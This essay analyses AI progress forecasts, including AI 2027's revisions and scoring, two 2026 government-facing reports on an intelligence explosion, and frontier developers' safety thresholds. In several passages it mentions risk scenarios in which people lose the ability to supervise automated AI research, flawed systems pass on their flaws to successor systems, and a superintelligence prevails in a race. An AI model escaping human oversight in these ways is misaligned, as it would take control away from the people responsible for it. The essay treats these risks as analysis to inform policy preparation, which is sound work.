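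"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a technology's effects depend on how quickly people and organisations change the way they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. A hospital or court may be just as slow to reorganise around AI, however good the AI is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position in November 2026, when they launched a research organisation to study such bottlenecks. They chart responses to AI by how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously the person takes the bottlenecks in its way. They use the term "technological determinism" for the view that superintelligence will sweep the bottlenecks aside, which they attribute to many heads of AI companies. They want to take both AI's power and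 the bottlenecks seriously. They expect AI to be transformative and consider the automation of AI research worth studying, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

The two accounts conflict less than one might expect over the period before superintelligence. By October 2027 in the scenario, AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year. The decisive step takes place inside OpenBrain, which can use its own AI for research without waiting for customers to reorganise, so an argument about slow adoption in hospitals does not apply to that step. A better objection is that good judgement is hard to train, because a company can easily check whether code runs but may wait months to learn whether a research idea was good. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance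 on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that such judgement is hard to train, but in their scenario the company solves the problem in only six months.

Kapoor and colleagues also want a broad set of defences, of which alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, the most neglected. Resilience is attractive under uncertainty because a hospital that can keep running through a cyberattack is better off whether AI progress is fast, slow or stalled. But institutions take years to reform, so a short lead time would hamper this work as much as any other safeguard. Resilience would also be little use against the superintelligence in the race ending, so anyone who gives that ending even a modest probability needs other safeguards too.

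### How GPT-5 came to count as a refutation

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Many users found it only modestly better than the company's previous models, and some asked for the old one back. Two days later David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had depended on a rapid takeoff in which one leading model improved itself and left the others behind, and that the leading models were instead clustered together. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

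Sacks was right that the leading models were clustered in performance, and this counts against *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months. The rest of his argument does not follow, because *AI 2027* predicted that models would not yet be able to improve themselves in August 2025. Its chapter on mid-2025 is titled "Stumbling Agents", and it puts the automation of coding in March 2027, 19 months after GPT-5's release. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes, close to the trend through earlier models.

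The mood changed well beyond Washington. In January 2026, the podcaster Rob Wiblin recalled that expectations of AGI within a few years had swept the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models. By the end of the year, he said, forecasts put AGI even further away than they had before those models came out. His 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* examines why.

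Measured progress was steadier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares end-of-year scores with the median forecasts from a survey. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and AI reached 40.7%. AI scored 72.6% on a test of simple computer tasks, against a forecast of 60%, and 82% on a hacking test, against a forecast of 62%. It fell short of the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, where the best score was 81% and forecasters had expected 88%. By these measures, AI kept improving at its usual fast pace in 2025, though people who had expected a leap from GPT-5 thought progress had stopped.

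A year earlier, the policy researcher Anton Leicht had described this danger in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024). Leicht expected that a plateau in AI progress would make policymakers complacent, while industry pressed them to remove safeguards to restart progress. The plateau would also damage the credibility of anyone who had warned of rapid change, and policymakers would then distrust those advocates' new proposals as well as their old ones.

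Risks can build up during a plateau. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so when researchers find a better method, they can immediately apply it at a much larger scale. Businesses also keep connecting AI to their systems, and a new model with an unfamiliar flaw would spread through those connections at once. Leicht points out that the weaknesses of early chatbots did little harm because hardly anyone depended on them.

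A rebound can ruin a plan even if it only returns progress to its old trend and so is not a discontinuity. In the earlier example, a safeguard takes 18 months and the capability it guards against is 36 months away. Suppose progress stops for 24 months and then catches up all at once. A regulator who works through the lull has the safeguard ready in month 18, but one who shelves it and starts over when progress resumes finishes in month 42, six months late, even though the capability arrives when the original trend predicted.

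Leicht thought a plateau would probably come from investors losing patience or from a change of technical approach. Neither had happened by August 2025. The episode suggests that his argument applies even when progress only appears to have plateaued. This is worse for people who have to issue warnings, because one disappointing product can create that appearance.

Leicht advised stating openly that progress might stall, not overselling what the next model will do, and arguing for government staff and expertise that would be useful however fast AI progresses. He has since added, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, that alarm can also prompt the wrong response. His example is France, which responded to German rearmament in the 1930s by continuing to build the Maginot Line, fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

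People could doubt short timelines and still worry about preparedness. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at only about 6%, but still described society as underprepared.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones in 2026. The table gives each man's median date for AGI and for an earlier milestone, when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones.

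| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coding | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January 2026, newspapers noticed the later dates, and the Guardian reported in a headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in such coverage. Several articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. Some also compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, or mistook a figure based on Lifland's assumptions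 for Kokotajlo's view.

Such errors have a large effect. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that superintelligence might now emerge closer to 2034. A reader who remembered 2027 would see a delay of seven years, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half. The two figures also refer to different milestones, superintelligence and AGI, so neither the seven years nor the relief in eWeek's title closely reflects how far he had changed his mind.

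Within three months, the forecasts reversed and moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, based on how much one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a doubling time of four months, this change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

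The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of this happening so soon at under 4%. They all now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

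Their subtitle was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". It left out most of the uncertainty, although they had spent a year correcting journalists for doing the same. Nine days later, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, told readers of a trade publication for US government staff that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, an idea White House advisers had declared dead fifteen months earlier.

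Mowshowitz thought the group had overshot a little. He put the chance that an AI could take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half, and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the default. He also thought many of those changing their minds should have done so months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration in public.

Forecasters should change their estimates when the evidence changes, and this group published its reasons each time. But a legislature cannot rewrite a bill every quarter, and dates that move later and then earlier again look like guesswork to someone who sees only the headlines. The range is steadier than the median. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's range for automated coding ran from January 2027 to April 2030, which still included the late-2029 median he had given in January. A plan that works anywhere in that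 range would have remained workable through all of his revisions that year.

### How the forecasts had scored by late 2026

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. For each measure, they estimated how fast the world had moved compared with the scenario, and the average was about 65% of the scenario's pace. More data raised this to about 75% by July, and the following month they put it at 70–90%.

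| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion a year | About $65 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Largest training run, late 2025 | Far larger than any before | Probably none much larger than in February 2025 |
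| One company clearly ahead | By 3–9 months | Anthropic and OpenAI roughly level in November 2026 |

Revenue has grown faster than AI 2027 predicted, while benchmark scores, company valuations and the size of training runs have grown more slowly. The single dominant company it described has not emerged. Its descriptions of daily life with AI have mostly been accurate. As it predicted, companies advertised personal assistants that could book a trip, but few people used them, while programmers adopted coding agents in large numbers.

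The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% average relied heavily on benchmarks and the construction of data centres. The forecasters' own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which drives everything that happens in the scenario's 2027, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That is a fair sign that customers found AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI was speeding up research as much as predicted.

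By November 2026 this had apparently reversed, and Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one comes from a single company and is an estimate with a wide range. If it is even roughly right, though, the measure on which the scenario had seemed most wrong was ahead of schedule within a year.

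Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the scenario with other forecasts. Looking back over 18 months, he found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. They thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts were closer but still underestimated progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that when they promised something in six months, it tended to arrive in six to 18.

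The largest errors were in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026. He had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but AI had reached 94% by September.

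Other forecasters could learn from Todd's explanation of this error. Scores on many tests grow at a steady proportional rate, so a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects it to gain another two points will be surprised when it reaches 8%, even though the trend has not changed.

Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, although his figure for its pace comes from its own authors. His review also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one important point. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by this stage, and he finds that there has been none. People who judged AI by its effect on the economy therefore had good reason to think that little was happening, even though AI was making large gains on the mathematics tests.

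The graded predictions cover a period in which humans still did most of the research, so their accuracy doesn't settle whether the scenario is right about its most important events, which happen in 2027. If the world keeps moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, AI will automate coding between about June 2027 and January 2028. A regulator who took GPT-5 as a reason to wait, and in December 2026 began work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to put in place, would not finish until June 2028.

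## Two reports written for governments in 2026

Regulators deciding in 2026 whether to start work on such a safeguard could consult two reports written for them. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which they described several possible rates of progress without choosing among them. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) examined only the fastest rate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and told governments how to prepare for it.

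### Four scenarios without probabilities

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* as a shared scientific basis for decisions about AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts worked on the 2026 edition. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, where most frontier models come from.

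The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers had the final say. The writers disagreed about the pace of AI. They included Tom Davidson, who built the takeoff model for Open Philanthropy, and Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology. They would have struggled to agree on one forecast, and they used four scenarios from the OECD for progress up to 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical comparison |
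|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does some tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can handle longer tasks but is poor at learning new skills | Discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
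| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible and find little expert consensus on which is most likely. A planner can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in each, but they are much less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because two officials could cite the report in support of opposite decisions. For example, suppose an acceleration would have a 25% chance of causing the loss. Under the 5% threshold from the earlier example, an official who gives the fourth scenario a 25% chance should prepare, since the chance of loss is 6.25%, while one who gives it a 10% chance should not, since the chance of loss is 2.5%.

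The fourth scenario is also milder than an intelligence explosion, since it ends in 2030 with AI that resembles a capable remote worker. Only a passage on AI-assisted research covers the more extreme possibility that decades of progress could happen in years if each advance in automated research makes the next one easier.

### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

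Faster progress makes the dilemma worse. The trials of AI-assisted attack planning mentioned earlier took almost a year. If progress were ten times faster, by the end of a trial that long the tested model would be out of date by nearly ten years of progress at today's pace.

The dilemma is less severe for preparations that a government can leave unused, such as an emergency plan, than for rules that companies must obey immediately. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations, but it calls contingency planning across several scenarios "essential".

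The report goes out of date quickly, so Bengio's team began to issue shorter Key Updates between editions. The first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* came out in October 2025. In its foreword, Bengio wrote that significant changes could occur within months, sometimes weeks.

The February 2026 edition shows why the updates were needed. It covers evidence published before December 2025, including a survey in which experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2030. By September 2026, AI's overall score was already well above that. Bengio and colleagues also projected that AI would complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030, assuming that task length doubles every seven months. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used a doubling time of about three months and extrapolated to tasks of several months by mid-2028.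 The task lengths are not directly comparable because the first projection assumes an 80% success rate and the second assumes 50%, but the doubling time had more than halved.

### What 18 forecasters expected

The *International AI Safety Report* takes its only probabilities of an acceleration from a pilot study. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would put AI four years ahead of its earlier trend. The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

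The organisers then asked the forecasters how their estimates would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. People who have to persuade sceptics can use this result, because it identifies in advance an observation that would remove most of the disagreement. Better scores on day-long research tasks would not have had the same effect, since many forecasters already expected them by 2027.

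The forecasters disagreed much more about the consequences. They considered four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. An adviser who convinces a sceptical official that AI progress will accelerate may therefore still have to explain why that would be dangerous.

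METR treats the results as only suggestive. Some participants seem to have understood the questions differently, and their answers to several questions differed by multiple orders of magnitude. Bengio and colleagues call the study a pilot but don't mention that it had only 18 forecasters.

### How automated research could feed on itself

Chan and colleagues had more recent evidence. By September 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the companies that build it, and Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision had risen from 1% to 26% in five months. Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

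They describe the loop of self-improvement as a growing workforce, in which each better model adds to the research staff that produces the next one. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as better chips ran better chip-design tools, but people still did most of the work. The loop could be stronger for AI because each advance lets AI take over more of the research.

OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in the equivalent of a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that the figure could be ten times too high or too low. By comparison, leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI with expert-level research skills will cost about as much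 to run as today's models. If it costs 100 times as much, the figure falls to 200,000.

However, more researchers do not guarantee faster progress. Good ideas get harder to find, and researchers need computers and data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and others take time.

### When each improvement speeds up the next

To weigh a growing workforce against the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, Chan and colleagues use a formula from the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured for example by how many AI researchers a fixed stock of computers can run. Once AI does all the research,

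growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *A* doubles, the workforce doubles, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. But the remaining ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The returns to research effort, *r*, are λ ÷ β, so progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, continues at the same rate when *r* is exactly 1, and slows when *r* is below 1.

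In the simplest version λ equals 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(1 − 1/*r*), and a tenfold pace requires

improvement in software = 10^(*r* ÷ (*r* − 1))

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* ranging from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* is 1.2, software has to become a million times better before progress is ten times as fast, compared with about 130 times better if *r* is 1.9.

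Chan and colleagues write that the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years. In their supplement, they average the estimates for three fields of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^0.39, so software needs to improve about 370-fold, or 8.5 doublings, for the pace to increase tenfold. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does at today's pace. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and all 8.5 take about 17 months.

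The same method gives different results for other values:

| Assumption | Software improvement needed for a tenfold pace | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.2, λ = 1 | 1,000,000-fold | 37 months |
| *r* = 1.39, λ = 1 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| *r* = 1.39, λ = 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 370-fold | 17 months |
| *r* = 1.9, λ = 1 | 130-fold | 14 months |

The 1.5 years therefore describe an average case and do not hold for the whole range from 1.2 to 1.9. They also depend on an unusual λ of 1.40, at which doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives 1 as the upper limit for λ in the standard theory, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Chan and colleagues list this duplication as an obstacle themselves, but their λ implies that adding researchers makes each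 one more productive.

The starting pace matters even more. A doubling every 4.5 months is slightly more than a sixfold improvement each year. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a central estimate of about threefold, with a range of two to six. At threefold, the first doubling takes 7.6 months, and the 17 months become 29. But the calculation leaves out any immediate boost from adding millions of AI researchers to a few thousand people, which could make the first doubling much shorter.

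Suppose the dangerous capability in the earlier example, which is 36 months away on the current trend, depends only on software, and AI research becomes fully automated today. In the average case, the capability would arrive in about 17 months, a month before a regulator could have the 18-month safeguard ready. But AI research is not yet fully automated, so a regulator who starts now has more than 17 months.

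### How uncertain r is

The estimates of *r* come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which compares the growth in research papers with improvements in software efficiency. For language models, the 90% interval for *r* runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above 1. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning extend well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Chan and colleagues say in their main text that the uncertainty is substantial but give the intervals only in an endnote.

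Papers are a poor measure of research effort. For example, language models rely on a technique inspired by computer vision research, which a count of language papers would miss. Computing power also grew quickly over the period the data cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on having more computers. If so, the true *r* is lower. It could also be higher, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training and the possibility that one brilliant AI researcher achieves more than any number of mediocre ones.

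Ho and Whitfill also outline a method based on OpenAI's staff and spending, in which *r* is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research inputs. Their figures give 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96, which is just below the threshold of 1. This uses the slower estimate of software progress, in which efficiency triples each year. With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, the same calculation gives about 1.6. A government therefore cannot determine from the available data whether *r* is above or below 1, although this is the most important fact about the loop.

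Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments instead of further analyzing old data. For instance, a company could give its researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and see how much the amount affects what they discover.

### Whether a shortage of computers could stop it

The formula above leaves out the limited supply of computers for experiments, which was also the main limit on progress in Aschenbrenner's forecast. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research. In a standard economic model, this divides the effective value of *r* by three, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6. AI would still help improve AI, but each round would help less than the one before.

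Better thinking might make up for a shortage of computers, as Aschenbrenner expected it to do in part. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more strongly the companies responded by increasing computing power per employee, the easier it should be to replace one with the other. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, AI researchers can largely make up for missing computers, while if it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds them back.

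Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58, well above 1. They also tried a second model in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew. With this second model, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

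The data, 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, are too weak to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

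Chan and colleagues accept that an explosion driven by software is probably impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models. However, researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

A bottleneck could also limit the speed of progress without preventing a large acceleration. In the similarly titled essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson discusses a formula in which even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. If computers and researchers have equal weight, the formula is

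speed-up = (0.5 + 0.5 × *N*^(−0.2))^(−5)

where *N* is the increase in the research workforce. A workforce 100 times as large speeds up progress sixfold. As *N* grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 32, and at that speed a year's progress takes less than two weeks. No company could afford the workforce needed to get close to the limit, but a sixfold speed-up would already compress a year of progress into two months.

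### Data, stubborn tasks and waiting

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can produce their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. AI research suits this approach fairly well, because an AI system can change some code and measure whether the resulting model improves. Biology may instead depend on slow, expensive laboratory work. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers much earlier than superhuman biologists, which would give society more time to respond in some fields than in others.

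Tasks that only people can do would also limit the acceleration. If they make up 10% of the work on a project, automating the other 90% cannot make the project more than ten times as fast, even if the AI finishes instantly. To go beyond that, AI must take over some of the remaining 10%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run, which adds workers, and making it more capable, which reduces the share of tasks reserved for people. The usual formula for *r* counts only workers. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation advances quickly enough to overcome this limit, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

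There is also no direct evidence on how much waiting for models to train would slow the loop. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the average case above, every doubling after the second takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about 16 days. Software could improve that fast only if most improvements did not require training a new model from scratch. Companies can improve an existing model with further training, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

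Ord shows that the time each round takes strongly affects what kind of acceleration is possible. Under the standard formula, progress becomes infinite on a particular date whenever *r* is above 1. This cannot happen if every round takes some minimum time, however large the improvements become. Progress could still be faster than exponential, so regulators should not find the result very comforting. But it suggests that requiring a minimum interval between generations of AI would be a practical way to slow the loop.

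In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used a rough calculation to conclude that the loop was probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself in September 2026. They added that the feedback appeared to be getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree on both points.

### What governments should do

Chan and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion would create dangers faster than society could respond to them. For example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while somebody has to manufacture vaccines and give them to each person. People could also lose the ability to supervise AI research, and a flawed system might then pass on its flaws to its successors. And a government or company with a small lead might gain so much power that courts, voters or rivals could no longer restrain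 it.

Their most immediate request is for governments to find out more about what AI companies are doing. They suggest that governments consider making companies report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their software is improving, and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu had to guess part of this spending breakdown, so such reports could help settle whether computing power is a bottleneck. Independent inspectors could also work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants. Existing laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure.

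The evidence dilemma is hardest for a government that has to wait for evidence to appear. A reporting rule partly resolves it by producing evidence sooner. The rule is also much less burdensome than slowing AI development, so it is worth having even if an intelligence explosion is unlikely.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety conditions for continuing development, limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, and the ability to pause particular research in data centres. Countries would need ways to check that others were complying with any agreement to slow down. They should make clear how they would respond if another country automated its AI research on a large scale, since a misunderstanding could lead to war.

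Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse these powers by using a badly designed mechanism to slow down every company except one it favours. They also ask governments to weigh the harm of delaying benefits such as new medicines. The paper does not explain how to design a mechanism that avoids favouritism, although legislators may ask about this first.

The third request is that governments prepare society to adapt. They should write emergency plans for sudden unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, and learn to use AI safely in their own work so that they can respond faster. Because officials could misuse AI too, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring government systems to follow the law and giving citizens tools to detect and challenge abuses.

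All of this has to happen in advance. The paper asks governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but concedes in an endnote that nobody has defined one precisely. Suppose an agency waits for three doublings, each shorter than the last, before it acts. By the arithmetic above, it would wait ten and a half months in the average case, leaving about six and a half before progress is ten times as fast. Few governments could write a law and set up an inspectorate in that time.

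### Which report an official can use

Much of the difference in tone between the two reports comes from their different purposes. Six of the September paper's 22 authors, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had also written or advised on February's *International AI Safety Report*, which had to represent a wide range of expert opinion and avoid recommendations. In September they were free to argue that the possibility of an intelligence explosion should be an urgent priority. They also had nine months of new evidence.

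OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz were among those who wrote the September paper. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they all wrote in a personal capacity. Insiders know better than anyone how much research AI can do, and their request for inspectors in their own companies counts in their favour. But their employers also benefit if investors believe that AI is about to improve enormously, and large companies can afford to follow new rules more easily than small ones. Companies took part in the *International AI Safety Report* only as reviewers, so a government can more easily cite it without seeming to take an industry's side.

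The *International AI Safety Report* is a good starting point for an official who needs a description of AI that many governments can accept. Chan and colleagues list what to measure, which is more useful for drafting a reporting requirement. Neither report gives its own probability of an intelligence explosion.

Chan and colleagues write that automating AI research "could" trigger an intelligence explosion, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and attach conditions to the tenfold acceleration. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a summary the same day, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which keeps the word "could" but drops some of the other caution. In the summary, limits that governments "should consider" become a "speed limit" that they should prioritise. It also refers to superintelligent systems where the paper mostly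 uses "superhuman", and omits the warning that a government might use such limits to help a favoured company.

The press coverage was uneven. In the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, Olson (2026) reported the authors as saying that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, although the paper's word was "could". Further down, Olson wrote that an explosion is far from certain and listed most of the obstacles. The article also reported that a year's advances could occur in weeks, but didn't explain that this would happen about a year and a half after full automation, and only if *r* stayed high and no other bottleneck appeared. Stan kept "could" and described the paper's extrapolation to 2028 as tentative.

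Olson and Stan both quoted the warning in the paper's final sentence that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. The sentence includes no date or probability.

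## Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress and METR's assessment

Several frontier developers have published rules for when to strengthen their safeguards. The rules deal with ambiguous evidence by setting in advance what the company will treat as a warning and how it will respond. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met one of its thresholds, for AI that accelerates AI research. METR had just spent eleven weeks measuring that acceleration at the company, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

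### How developers plan for a jump

A safety framework of this kind has three parts. The threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger protection, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The required response lists what the company must then do, such as securing the model against theft. The safety margin is a warning level set somewhat below the threshold, which the company needs because it tests its models only occasionally and safeguards take time to build.

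The necessary margin depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a dangerous ability corresponds to 100 points on some test and scores rise by ten points a year. The company tests every four months, and its safeguards take six months to finish. In the worst case, a model passes the alarm just after a test, and the safeguards are ready ten months later. Scores rise by a little over eight points in that time, so an alarm at 91 is early enough. If the pace doubles, the model's score rises from 91 to 100 in less than five and a half months, and the safeguards are more than four months late. A sudden jump of ten points could carry a model past both the alarm and the threshold between two tests.

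In its 2025 safety paper, Google DeepMind assumes that such jumps will not happen if developers gradually increase their inputs, mainly computing power and research effort. On this assumption, a company can test one model, extrapolate a little and choose a sensible margin for the next. But the assumption ties progress to inputs rather than calendar time. If AI starts to supply most of the research effort, that input can multiply within months, and a margin that once lasted a year may last only weeks. Google DeepMind accepts that automated research could accelerate progress in this way.

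Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework first released in September 2023, includes a threshold for the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of meeting it. Anthropic could build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate.

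To meet Anthropic's threshold, progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration. By the formula used for past technologies, a year at twice the old pace is a discontinuity of one year.

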